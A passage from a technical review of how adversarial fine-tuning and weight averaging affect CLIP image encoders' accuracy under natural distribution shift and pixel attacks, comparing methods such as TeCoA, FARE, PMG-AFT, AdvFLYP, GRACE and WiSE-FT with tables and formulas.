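LoRA recovered about a third of what TeCoA had lost on the combined average and also raised ImageNet accuracy. It gave no such benefit in ordinary fine-tuning, where the combined average was slightly lower than with all weights trainable, so restricting the weight updates seems to matter mainly when the training images are attacked.

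VPT presumably stands for visual prompt tuning, which adds trainable inputs to the encoder and leaves its weights unchanged. If so, PMG-AFT with VPT lost over 5 points on the combined average even though the original weights did not change. It still did much better than the version that trained every weight. Chopra and colleagues do not report results for the natural shifts separately, so this improvement could come mostly from the unrelated datasets.

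### Distorted features

Fine-tuning could also reduce accuracy by moving the embeddings of sketches and other unfamiliar images away from those of ImageNet photographs of the same class. Chopra and colleagues tested this by collecting 100 embeddings per class for ImageNet images, for shifted images and for attacked ones. They scaled each embedding to length one and averaged the embeddings within each class to find its centre. With $\mu^c_{\text{ID}}$ for the centre of class $c$ on ImageNet and $\mu^c_{\text{OOD}}$ for its centre on shifted images, the alignment is

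$$\text{alignment}_c = \big\langle \mu^c_{\text{ID}},\, \mu^c_{\text{OOD}} \big\rangle$$

averaged over classes. They also estimated local dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which an image's 20 nearest neighbours spread out. A rise suggests that the images of a class are less neatly arranged. The table compares these measurements with average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

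| Method | Alignment, shifted images | Alignment, attacked images | Rise in local dimension, shifted images | Average shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT | 0.91 | 0.57 | 1.1 | 56.1% |
| GRACE | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.8 | 54.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.48 | 2.7 | 56.0% |
| TeCoA | 0.78 | 0.72 | 4.7 | 37.2% |

TeCoA has the lowest alignment on shifted images and by far the lowest accuracy. Among the other three methods, accuracy doesn't consistently rise with alignment. GRACE has better alignment than ordinary fine-tuning but is less accurate on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

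Alignment ignores the other classes, so it may not reflect how well an encoder separates them. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would have perfect alignment but could not tell a dog from a car. The formula also does not rescale the class centres to length one. Averaging widely scattered embeddings gives a shorter centre, so the score can fall even if the centre still points in the same direction.

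The comparison omits zero-shot CLIP, so it doesn't establish how much of TeCoA's poor alignment came from fine-tuning. It also omits FARE and PMG-AFT. FARE would be a useful test because its loss directly penalises changes to the embeddings of ImageNet photographs, yet it still dropped 21 points on ImageNet-R in this study. The penalty evidently didn't keep the embeddings of renditions from changing.

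Sharpness, the other quantity in the bound, explains the drop in accuracy under distribution shift even less well. TeCoA found a flatter solution than ordinary fine-tuning, with about half the maximum curvature in its loss, but its accuracy under shift was 19 points lower. Chopra and colleagues mainly connect sharpness with vulnerability to attacks. WiSE-FT, for example, had high curvature and zero robust accuracy.

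### Lower sensitivity to pixel changes

Resistance to attacks requires an encoder whose output changes little when pixels change slightly. That could come at a price if the encoder also stops responding to details that distinguish one class from another. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured this sensitivity by adding random noise $n$ to unattacked images and computing how far the embedding moved relative to its length:

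$$S(x) = \frac{\|\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

For small noise, the change in the embedding is approximately $J n$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels. If each pixel's noise is uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jn\|_2^2 = \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\,\|J\|_F^2$$

The measure therefore reflects the encoder's response averaged over all directions in pixel space, while an attack looks for the most damaging direction.

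Adversarial fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, with attacks of 1/255, reduced CLIP's sensitivity by orders of magnitude on images from 16 datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning on TinyImageNet reduced it somewhat. FARE preserved more sensitivity than TeCoA or PMG-AFT did. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 1/255.

| Encoder | Sensitivity to noise | Clean accuracy, 16 datasets | Robust accuracy, 16 datasets |
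|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | Highest | 61.5% | 2.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Somewhat lower | 55.8% | 2.9% |
| FARE | Much lower | 51.0% | 20.0% |
| PMG-AFT | Lower than FARE | 42.3% | 28.8% |
| TeCoA | Lower than FARE | 40.3% | 26.5% |

Less sensitive encoders were less accurate on clean images. But the encoders also differ in their losses and in how closely training held them to the original CLIP, so this pattern doesn't show that low sensitivity caused the lower accuracy. The 16 datasets include ImageNet but none of the five natural-shift sets.

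The same experiments roughly show how much of the drop comes from attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning on TinyImageNet lowered average clean accuracy by 5.7 points. TeCoA lowered it by 21.3 points with attacks of 1/255, the smallest perturbation size, and by 25.9 points with attacks of 4/255. Most of the loss therefore occurred even with the smallest attacks. Making the attacks four times as large added a little under 5 points for TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE.

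Low sensitivity to pixel noise can't by itself explain the losses on sketches. The ImageNet classifiers that Croce and colleagues trained from scratch with attacks of 4/255 must also respond weakly to small pixel changes, yet they became better at recognising sketches and renditions. An encoder that ignores fine texture should lose relatively little accuracy on sketches. The explanation fits unusual photographs better, because recognising a partly hidden or oddly lit object may depend on small details. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing sensitivity to pixel noise with accuracy on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet.

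### ImageNet photographs or web data

Another possibility is that the damage comes from fine-tuning on ImageNet, whose labelled photographs are very different from CLIP's pre-training data. In the supplement to their 2026 paper, Xing and colleagues report fine-tuning ViT-B/32 without attacks, once on 100,000 image-text pairs from the web and once on 100,000 ImageNet images, 100 from each class. They tested both encoders on 14 datasets, mostly of classes outside ImageNet.

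| Test | Zero-shot CLIP | After web data | After ImageNet data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 14 datasets | 62.03% | 62.14% | 60.46% |
| ImageNet | 59.75% | 59.69% | 67.19% |
| Car models | 52.13% | 52.94% | 46.61% |
| Dishes of food | 83.83% | 83.06% | 77.99% |
| Flowers | 65.62% | 65.56% | 62.29% |

Fine-tuning on web data left the average almost unchanged, while fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered it by 1.6 points. The drop was mostly in tasks with many similar classes, such as car models and food. Xing and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning data should resemble the pre-training data. But they don't say which loss they used in each run. Web captions cannot serve as class labels, so the runs may have differed in their loss as well as their data.

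Adding attacks affected accuracy far more than changing the data. On the same 14 datasets, TeCoA, which trained on attacked ImageNet images, averaged 51.4%, and a comparable method that trained on attacked web images averaged 54.3%. Attacks lowered accuracy by about 9 points with ImageNet data and 8 with web data, while without attacks the two kinds of data differed by 1.7 points. These differences are approximate because the adversarial runs used about ten times as many images and a higher learning rate.

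### AdvFLYP: adversarial fine-tuning on web data

The method that used attacked web images is AdvFLYP (Adversarially Finetune Like You Pretrain), the main proposal of Xing and colleagues. Like FLYP, it fine-tunes CLIP with CLIP's own contrastive loss, but it adds adversarial training. Xing and colleagues drew one million image-text pairs at random from LAION-400M as a stand-in for CLIP's training data.

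In TeCoA, the attacker tries to make each image look less like its correct class. In AdvFLYP, the attacker alters all 256 images in a batch together, to make the contrastive loss for the whole batch as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N} \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}\big(\{(x_i+\delta_i,\, t_i)\}_{i=1}^N\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

AdvFLYP trains the image encoder to match each attacked image to its own caption, while the text encoder stays frozen. The attacks take two steps at 1/255. The full version also penalises changes in the embeddings and in the probabilities that link images to captions.

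The table compares this full version with the PMG-AFT encoder that the same researchers trained on ImageNet.

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | PMG-AFT, ImageNet data | AdvFLYP, web data | AdvFLYP, change from CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.75% | 61.74% | 52.43% | −7.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 65.10% | 59.94% | 60.40% | −4.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.47% | 36.91% | 37.07% | −2.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 29.71% | 12.32% | 13.32% | −16.4 |
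| ObjectNet | 33.28% | 21.47% | 22.36% | −10.9 |

AdvFLYP was more accurate than PMG-AFT on all four shifts, by at most one point on clean images and by 0.3 to 1.5 points under attack at 1/255. On ImageNet itself, AdvFLYP was about 9 points less accurate on clean images and 8 points less accurate under attack.

AdvFLYP lost much less effective robustness than PMG-AFT, but almost all of this advantage comes from its lower accuracy on ImageNet photographs rather than better recognition of renditions. Lower ImageNet accuracy reduces the accuracy expected under shift. By the same rough trend lines as before, AdvFLYP lost only about 1 point of effective robustness on ImageNet-R and none on ImageNet-Sketch, while PMG-AFT lost about 6 and 3. The lines are also unreliable at AdvFLYP's ImageNet accuracy, which is below AlexNet's.

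These results are some evidence against the idea that CLIP loses accuracy on drawings because fine-tuning on photographs makes it forget them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that at least 7.9% of LAION images are renditions, so AdvFLYP's million training images probably included at least about 80,000 renditions. If the lack of drawings in ImageNet were the main problem, AdvFLYP should have kept much more accuracy on ImageNet-R than PMG-AFT did.

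However, AdvFLYP lost more accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs than on renditions, while PMG-AFT lost accuracy on renditions and gained it on ImageNet. Training on web data may have prevented damage specific to renditions, and adversarial training may have made the encoder less accurate in general. Alternatively, training with ImageNet labels may have raised PMG-AFT's ImageNet score, and the choice of data may otherwise have made little difference.

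Both readings leave a large loss on unusual photographs unexplained. AdvFLYP lost over half of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A and a third on ObjectNet, nearly as much as PMG-AFT. Something other than fine-tuning on ImageNet must cause most of these losses.

### The contrastive loss and richer text

AdvFLYP changes the training images, the texts and the loss together, so Xing and colleagues also varied some of these separately. Changing the loss alone brought no clear benefit. When they used FLYP's contrastive loss on attacked ImageNet images with ordinary class prompts, average clean accuracy on the 14 datasets was 51.7%, compared with 51.4% for TeCoA, and robust accuracy was about a point lower than TeCoA's.

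They then had a vision-language model write a description of up to 50 words for every ImageNet training image. Adversarial fine-tuning on these image-text pairs, with the contrastive loss and both penalties, gave 36.9% average robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, compared with 33.9% for PMG-AFT and 37.7% for AdvFLYP. Fine-tuning on descriptive captions of ordinary ImageNet images therefore achieved about four fifths of AdvFLYP's gain over PMG-AFT, though some of that gain could come from the penalty on embeddings, which PMG-AFT lacks. They don't report clean accuracy for this encoder, so the experiment can't show whether captions help preserve it.

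Following the pre-training procedure more closely does not always help. In ordinary fine-tuning, FLYP works better when it updates both encoders, but training the text encoder as well as the image encoder lowered AdvFLYP's clean accuracy from 55.8% to 53.8% and its robust accuracy from 37.7% to 33.9%. Both accuracies rose steadily as the number of image-text pairs from the web increased.

### Penalties on changes in the outputs

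The penalties in AdvFLYP provide some of the clearest evidence about how to reduce the loss, because Xing and colleagues added them one at a time. The penalty on embeddings is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}} = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\big\|X^{\text{adv}}_{\theta} - X^{\text{adv}}_{\theta_0}\big\|_F + \big\|X^{\text{adv}}_{\theta} - X^{\text{clean}}_{\theta}\big\|_F\Big]$$

where each row of $X$ is an image embedding scaled to length one. The left-hand term keeps the attacked images' embeddings close to those that the original CLIP gives for the same attacked images. The right-hand term keeps them close to the current encoder's embeddings of the clean images. The penalty on probabilities has the same two parts and follows PMG-AFT.

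The table gives averages over the 14 datasets, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Added penalty | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, robust | AdvFLYP, clean | AdvFLYP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 32.2% | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| Probabilities | 54.3% | 33.9% | 53.9% | 37.4% |
| Embeddings | 52.3% | 32.9% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Both | 54.2% | 33.9% | 55.8% | 37.7% |

Penalising changes in embeddings raised AdvFLYP's clean accuracy by 3.2 points without lowering robust accuracy. The same penalty helped TeCoA by only 1 point, while the penalty on probabilities helped TeCoA more. Xing and colleagues suggest that attacks on noisy web images shift embeddings further than attacks on labelled photographs do, so the embedding penalty is more useful for AdvFLYP.

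Comparing attacked images with clean ones seems to be an important part of these penalties. When Xing and colleagues removed this comparison in a smaller test with 100,000 pairs, keeping only the one with the original CLIP, average clean accuracy fell from 53.7% to 49.0% and robust accuracy fell slightly. Their formulas list the two comparisons in the opposite order from their description of this test, so it is not entirely certain which one they removed.

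The results with the penalties also give a reason to doubt that low sensitivity causes the loss of accuracy. On 256 ImageNet images, attacks rotated zero-shot CLIP's embeddings by an average of 34 degrees. They rotated AdvFLYP's by 6.8 degrees without the penalties and 5.6 degrees with them. The version with the penalties was less sensitive to attacks, but it was also more accurate on clean images.

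FARE holds embeddings in place more strictly, because its only target is the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. When Xing and colleagues trained it on ImageNet at 1/255, its clean accuracy on 14 other datasets averaged 59.5%, only 2.6 points below zero-shot CLIP. FARE preserved CLIP better but was much less resistant to attacks, with an average robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 21.0% on the same datasets, compared with 37.7% for the full version of AdvFLYP. The gains could be smaller on natural shifts, where the full version of AdvFLYP barely beat PMG-AFT.

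### GRACE: small weight changes, weight attacks and feature alignment

GRACE (Gram-aligned Robustness via Adaptive Curvature Estimation) is the method that Chopra and colleagues built to control drift, sharpness and feature distortion together. It uses LoRA to limit changes to the weights, and its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRACE}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{LAR}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LAR-AWP}} + \lambda_{\text{GV}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GV}}$$

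The task loss is ordinary cross-entropy on clean images. Another part of the training perturbs the weights as well as the pixels. At each step, it looks for a small weight change that raises the loss on attacked images, then trains the model to classify those images correctly despite the change. Layers with higher curvature receive more complex weight changes.

Chopra and colleagues argue that weight attacks imitate natural distribution shift. They report that both move embeddings by a similar distance, 6.9 for weight attacks and 6.6 for shifted images. But the embeddings could still move in different directions, so this is weak evidence that one can substitute for the other.

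The final part compares three embeddings of the same image: the clean one, the one after a pixel attack and the one after a weight attack. It penalises the volume of the solid that these vectors span. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the cosines of the angles between the three pairs of vectors, the volume is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GV}} \approx \sqrt{1 + 2abc - a^2 - b^2 - c^2}$$

A low volume doesn't guarantee that the embeddings agree. The volume is zero when all three vectors coincide, as intended, but also whenever they lie in one plane. For example, if a weight attack leaves the clean embedding unchanged, the volume is zero no matter how far the pixel attack moves the third vector.

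### What GRACE preserves

GRACE's main result is 57.0% accuracy on shifted data, compared with 57.4% for zero-shot CLIP. This is the combined average described above, which gives the eight unrelated datasets half the weight and leaves out ImageNet-A. The separate results for ViT-B/32 are less favourable. The last column uses the same trend lines as the earlier comparisons.

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRACE | GRACE, change from CLIP | GRACE, estimated change in effective robustness |
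|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.35% | 74.86% | 74.21% | +10.9 | |
| ImageNet-V2 | 56.48% | 63.75% | 62.60% | +6.1 | −6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 41.44% | 43.34% | 42.11% | +0.7 | −5 |
| ImageNet-R | 68.83% | 60.85% | 58.53% | −10.3 | −18 |
| ImageNet-A | 32.69% | 22.47% | 20.02% | −12.7 | −13 |
| Eight unrelated datasets | 59.31% | 57.21% | 59.61% | +0.3 | |

GRACE lost 10 points of accuracy on ImageNet-R and 13 on ImageNet-A. Because its ImageNet accuracy rose, these drops are lower bounds on its loss of effective robustness. On ImageNet-R, its effective robustness fell by an estimated 18 points, about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning (17), TeCoA (18) and PMG-AFT (16).

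GRACE is still clearly more accurate than the other adversarial methods. Under attacks of 4/255, it kept 25.4% accuracy on ImageNet and 23.4% on ImageNet-R, close to PMG-AFT's 26.8% and 22.1%. Its clean accuracy was 8 points higher than PMG-AFT's on ImageNet-R, 11 on ImageNet-Sketch and 12 on ImageNet-A. GRACE loses only 1 to 3 points more than ordinary fine-tuning on each natural distribution shift, and it also resists attacks.

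Chopra and colleagues report that GRACE raises average adversarial accuracy by about 13.6 points, from 8.8% for zero-shot CLIP to 22.4%. A quarter of that average is clean accuracy on ImageNet-A and a related set of naturally hard images, which is why zero-shot CLIP scores 8.8% despite having almost no accuracy under attack. The average understates GRACE's gain under attack because its clean accuracy on those hard images fell.

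With ViT-B/16, GRACE again lost accuracy, by 9.8 points on ImageNet-R and 18.9 points on ImageNet-A. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it was 2.2 points more accurate on ImageNet-R but 5.4 points less accurate on ImageNet-A.

### Which part of GRACE helps

Chopra and colleagues tested GRACE's parts on ViT-B/32, starting from ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA.

| Version | ImageNet | Combined average | Average adversarial accuracy |
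|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA only | 72.8% | 55.0% | 8.2% |
| LoRA and feature alignment | 72.0% | 56.5% | 8.6% |
| LoRA and weight attacks | 72.5% | 54.0% | 22.2% |
| All three | 74.2% | 57.0% | 22.4% |

Feature alignment raised the combined average by 1.5 points without weight attacks and by 3 points with them. This is the most direct evidence that stabilising features reduces the loss of robustness, but it doesn't show how much of the gain was on natural shifts. The weight attacks provided nearly all the resistance to pixel attacks and lowered the combined average by only one point.

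LoRA's role is less clear. GRACE's average accuracy on the three ImageNet shifts rose with LoRA rank, from 53.1% at rank 16 to 53.8% at rank 32 and 54.4% at rank 64. This suggests that preserving CLIP doesn't depend mainly on restricting the weights to a few directions, since a lower rank should then work better. Rank doesn't limit how far the weights move, however, so keeping them close to their original values could still help.

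Training on clean images may also be important for reducing the loss. TeCoA with LoRA had nearly the same average adversarial accuracy as GRACE without feature alignment, but its combined average was 9 points lower and its ImageNet accuracy was 12.5 points lower. GRACE's loss includes classification of clean images, while TeCoA trains only on attacked images. GRACE also uses weight attacks, which TeCoA does not, and Chopra and colleagues did not test GRACE without the clean-image loss. Adding clean images to TeCoA's training would be much simpler than using GRACE and could provide part of its advantage.

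## Can averaging weights with the original CLIP restore what was lost?

After ordinary fine-tuning, averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones restores CLIP's accuracy under natural distribution shift, and often raises it above the original model's. There seems to be no published test of whether averaging also restores accuracy on sketches, renditions or unusual photographs after adversarial fine-tuning. The original CLIP has almost no accuracy under adversarial attack, so moving the weights back towards it may recover clean accuracy but reduce robustness to attack.

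### Averaging after ordinary fine-tuning

The best-known method is WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), which Wortsman and colleagues proposed. They first fine-tune CLIP as usual and then take a weighted mean of each parameter's original and fine-tuned values:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original CLIP, $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned model and $\alpha$ the mixing coefficient, between 0 and 1. The result is a single network of the same size, so it takes no more compute to run than either model. Trying another value of $\alpha$ requires no further training.

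Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ for anyone who knows nothing about the images the model will process, because it was close to the best value in many of their experiments. A later method, AdaWiSE, chooses $\alpha$ by Bayesian optimisation while the model is in use (*Robust Fine-Tuning and Adaptation of Zero-Shot Models via Adaptive Weight-Space Ensembling*).

The table shows WiSE-FT results with $\alpha = 0.5$ for the ViT-L/14 that takes larger images, fine-tuned end to end on ImageNet. Changes are in percentage points.

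| Test set | WiSE-FT | Change from zero-shot CLIP | Change from fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.8% | +10.2 | +0.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 79.5% | +9.0 | +2.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.4% | +0.4 | +9.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 64.7% | +3.8 | +6.8 |
| ObjectNet | 71.1% | +2.0 | +7.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 79.9% | +2.2 | +14.5 |
| Average of the five shifts | 76.9% | +3.5 | +8.3 |

The averaged model is more accurate than both the original CLIP and the fine-tuned model on all six test sets. Using the test results to choose the best $\alpha$ would have raised average accuracy under distribution shift by only another half point.

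Effective robustness recovered less fully. Measured against the line that Crabbé and colleagues fitted to ordinary classifiers, zero-shot CLIP has about 38 points of effective robustness, the fine-tuned model 21 and the averaged model 28. The averaged model is well below zero-shot CLIP because it keeps the whole gain on ImageNet, though it is still the better choice for classifying sketches. Crabbé and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own collection of OpenAI and LAION models. The averaged models were often more accurate under shift than both of the models being averaged, while effective robustness fell gradually as the weights moved from the zero-shot model to the fine-tuned one.

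The method also works for other large models. Wortsman and colleagues report that averaging with $\alpha = 0.5$ improved BASIC-L, a larger image-text model, by over 7 points on the five shifts and 0.4 points on ImageNet compared with fine-tuning. A ViT-H/14 pre-trained on Google's labelled JFT images gained 2.2 points under shift at $\alpha = 0.8$, and its ImageNet accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned model's.

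Chopra and colleagues saw a much smaller benefit with ViT-B/32. Their WiSE-FT model averaged 56.1% on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, compared with 56.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 55.6% for zero-shot CLIP. The ImageNet-Sketch scores behind the first two averages may contain a copying error. The choice of $\alpha$ may also matter. Subtracting $\theta_0$ from both sides of the formula gives

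$$\theta_\alpha - \theta_0 = \alpha\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

so averaging shrinks the distance from the original weights by exactly the factor $\alpha$. Chopra and colleagues give relative distances of 0.08 for WiSE-FT and 0.38 for ordinary fine-tuning. If they averaged CLIP with that same fine-tuned model, $\alpha$ was only about 0.2, and the result should behave much like zero-shot CLIP. The averaged model had no robust accuracy, as one would expect when neither parent has any.

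### Why a straight path between two models can work

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a useless one. Take a network with two hidden units that computes

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x) = x$$

The units have input weights of 1 and −1, and output weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the two units doesn't change the function, but both the input weights and the output weights become −1 and 1. Averaging the swapped network with the original makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every $x$. Two networks trained from different random starts have many mismatches of this kind, and a network halfway between them does no better than chance.

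Fine-tuning starts from CLIP's own weights, so each unit in the fine-tuned model still corresponds to one in the original. Earlier research had shown that two models fine-tuned from the same starting point are often connected by a straight path in weight space along which the error stays low. This property is called linear mode connectivity. Wortsman and colleagues observed something similar between CLIP and its fine-tuned version. On ImageNet and all five shifts,

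$$\text{acc}(\theta_\alpha) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\text{acc}(\theta_0) + \alpha\,\text{acc}(\theta_1)$$

for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is the accuracy one would get by picking a model at random for each image, using the fine-tuned one with probability $\alpha$. On each test set, some $\alpha$ also gave higher accuracy than either end. These are observations about particular models, and Wortsman and colleagues call the exact shape of the error landscape an open problem.

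Linear connectivity means that the averaged model is not much worse than its parents, but it doesn't explain why it is better. Wortsman and colleagues looked for the reason in the simpler case where fine-tuning changes only the final linear layer. The class scores are then linear in the weights that differ, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores:

$$f(x,\theta_\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x,\theta_0) + \alpha\,f(x,\theta_1)$$

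When the two models disagree, the averaged model tends to follow the one that scores its top class by the larger margin. Zero-shot CLIP had the larger margins on shifted images, and the fine-tuned classifier had them on ImageNet. At $\alpha = 0.5$, CLIP overrode the fine-tuned classifier more often than the reverse on most of the shifts. The exception was ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet. Averaging therefore tends to favour each model on the images it handles best. This explanation is exact only when the encoder is frozen, but the largest gains came from models whose encoder was also fine-tuned.

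Other researchers have looked for properties that predict where on the path a model will do well. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) reports that the overall sharpness of the loss is an unreliable guide for CLIP, but that the sharpness of a few "straggler" layers tracks accuracy under shift. *Unveiling CLIP Dynamics* studies whether the path contains barriers (stretches of high error) and reports that understanding of when averaging helps is limited.

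*Models Out of Line* (2022) examines 33 models interpolated between the weights of three CLIP models and those of their fine-tuned versions. It breaks each image into waves of different frequencies. Each wave's amplitude is its strength, and the phases hold most of the image's structure, such as edges. Models whose predictions changed less when an image's amplitudes were replaced with another image's were also more accurate under shift, with $R^2$ often 0.9 or higher. The only natural shift in that experiment was ImageNet-V2, so the result may not extend to renditions or unusual poses.

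### Averaging several fine-tuned models

A model soup averages the weights of several networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model with different settings, such as learning rates. This improved ImageNet accuracy without making the model slower. The networks in such a soup have all learned the same task, whereas WiSE-FT averages a fine-tuned model with the original pre-trained one.

More recent methods treat fine-tuning as a movement in weight space. The task vector is the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, $\tau = \theta_1 - \theta_0$, and merging adds up several of these:

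$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\tau_i$$

With a single task vector, this is WiSE-FT with $\alpha = \lambda_1$.

*DisTaC* (2025) finds that merging fine-tuned CLIP models works poorly when their task vectors have very different lengths or when some of the models make low-confidence predictions. Its remedy is a short round of distillation, in which a model learns to copy a teacher's outputs. About 100 steps were enough to raise confidence while preserving the teacher's accuracy. The experiments use ordinary fine-tuning, but both problems could also affect adversarially fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues measured a larger change in CLIP's weights after adversarial fine-tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning, and adversarially trained classifiers tend to be less confident. Unequal lengths matter only when merging two or more task vectors. Low confidence could matter even when averaging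 with the original CLIP, because the more confident model would tend to dominate.

Averaging can also be part of adversarial training. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) interpolates parameters during training and reports better robustness to attacks for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. The method does not mix in weights from a model trained without a defence, such as the original CLIP.

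### Averaging CLIP with an adversarially fine-tuned encoder

WiSE-FT averages the weights of CLIP and an ordinarily fine-tuned model, which have different strengths and are both fairly accurate on sketches. An adversarially fine-tuned encoder, however, is usually less accurate than CLIP on shifted images, and CLIP is nearly useless under attack. If robust accuracy only matched the random-choice baseline above, averaging the two models equally would keep about half of the encoder's robust accuracy. It could keep less, since nobody has shown that the inequality holds for attacked images.

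Wang and colleagues included weight interpolation among the baselines for PMG-AFT. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet against attacks of 1/255 and tested on 16 datasets. Their table gives average clean and robust accuracy for the other models, but the interpolated model appears only as a point in a plot of these averages, without its scores or its $\alpha$.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-10 | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
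|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 60.0% | 17.4% | 1.7% |
| TeCoA | 47.0% | 27.0% | 10.3% |
| PMG-AFT | 55.7% | 32.0% | 17.9% |

According to Wang and colleagues, PMG-AFT beat all the other fine-tuning methods in the plot on both measures. The interpolated model must therefore have had less than 55.7% clean accuracy and less than 32.0% robust accuracy. A model with PMG-AFT's clean accuracy on a straight line between TeCoA and zero-shot CLIP in that plot would have 20.5% robust accuracy under PGD-10. On a similar plot for AutoAttack, it would have 4.6%.

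The choice of attack strongly affects how safe averaging looks. Zero-shot CLIP has almost two thirds of TeCoA's accuracy under PGD-10, but only a sixth under AutoAttack. Anyone who tests averaged models with a weak attack could therefore wrongly conclude that moving towards CLIP preserved most of their protection.

The experiment also shows how averaging with the original CLIP compares with using it as a guide during training. When the only addition to TeCoA was a penalty that keeps the encoder's class probabilities close to the original CLIP's, clean accuracy rose from 47.0% to 58.3% and robust accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 27.0% to 28.4%. A model on the straight line with the same clean accuracy would have 18.6% robust accuracy. Guidance during training therefore seems much better than a straight-line trade-off, although researchers who later retrained PMG-AFT on TinyImageNet found much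 larger losses of clean accuracy on ImageNet.

The 16 datasets include none of the five natural-shift sets. In its abstract, *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, the paper that introduced TeCoA, lists fine-tuning and visual prompt tuning as ways of adapting CLIP but doesn't mention weight averaging.

### Merging ordinary and adversarial task vectors

In the closest later study, *Tug-of-War No More* (2026), Dong, Qu and colleagues merge the task vector of an ordinarily fine-tuned vision-language model with that of an adversarially fine-tuned one, without retraining either. Simple merging produced a nearly linear trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. They attribute this to treating all weights alike, including those where the two kinds of training conflict.

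Dong and colleagues' method uses gradients to estimate how strongly each weight affects predictions under both objectives. It builds a mask for each task vector that keeps the weights that are stable under both and suppresses those that would disturb the other objective. It then refines the masks using small adversarial changes to the weights. They report consistently better trade-offs than earlier approaches. They don't mention natural distribution shifts in their abstract, and they start from two fine-tuned models, whereas WiSE-FT averages the original CLIP with a fine-tuned model.

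If the trade-off were also linear between the original CLIP and each encoder discussed earlier, averaging their weights would lose a fixed amount of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it recovered. The last column of the table gives this amount, which is the robust accuracy gained in fine-tuning divided by the clean accuracy lost. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the accuracies for TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ under attacks of 4/255, and Xing and colleagues measured those for PMG-AFT under attacks of 1/255.

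| Encoder | Test set | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy gained | Robust points per clean point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA⁴ | ImageNet-R | 13.6 | 41.9 | 3 |
| TeCoA⁴ | ImageNet-Sketch | 5.4 | 34.2 | 6 |
| FARE⁴ | ImageNet-R | 7.7 | 40.6 | 5 |
| FARE⁴ | ImageNet-Sketch | 2.9 | 30.9 | 11 |
| PMG-AFT | ImageNet-R | 5.2 | 34.7 | 7 |
| PMG-AFT | ImageNet-Sketch | 2.6 | 20.0 | 8 |
| PMG-AFT | ObjectNet | 11.8 | 9.5 | 0.8 |
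| PMG-AFT | ImageNet-A | 17.4 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

On renditions and sketches, this would be a poor trade. Recovering half of TeCoA⁴'s loss on ImageNet-R would add 6.8 points of clean accuracy but remove about 21 points of robust accuracy. The trade gets worse with gentler fine-tuning, because there is less clean accuracy to recover. It would be better on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, where PMG-AFT lost a lot of clean accuracy and gained little robustness. But the same weights are used for every image, so an $\alpha$ chosen to help with unusual photographs would also reduce robust accuracy on ordinary ones.

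The actual paths could be better or worse than a straight line. WiSE-FT's paths are better than straight for clean accuracy, but that isn't enough reason to expect the same for accuracy on attacked images. Staying close to the original weights also doesn't guarantee good accuracy under shift, since Chopra and colleagues' PMG-AFT encoder still lost accuracy there.

### Soups from one adversarially trained classifier

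Croce and colleagues give the most detailed results on averaging adversarially trained weights and testing on natural shifts. Their models are ImageNet classifiers, not CLIP. They began with a single ViT-B/16 trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 4/255 and fine-tuned copies of it for other purposes: one to resist $\ell_2$ attacks, one to resist $\ell_1$ attacks, and one to classify ordinary images. The fine-tuning on ordinary images lasted 100 epochs. They then mixed all four models:

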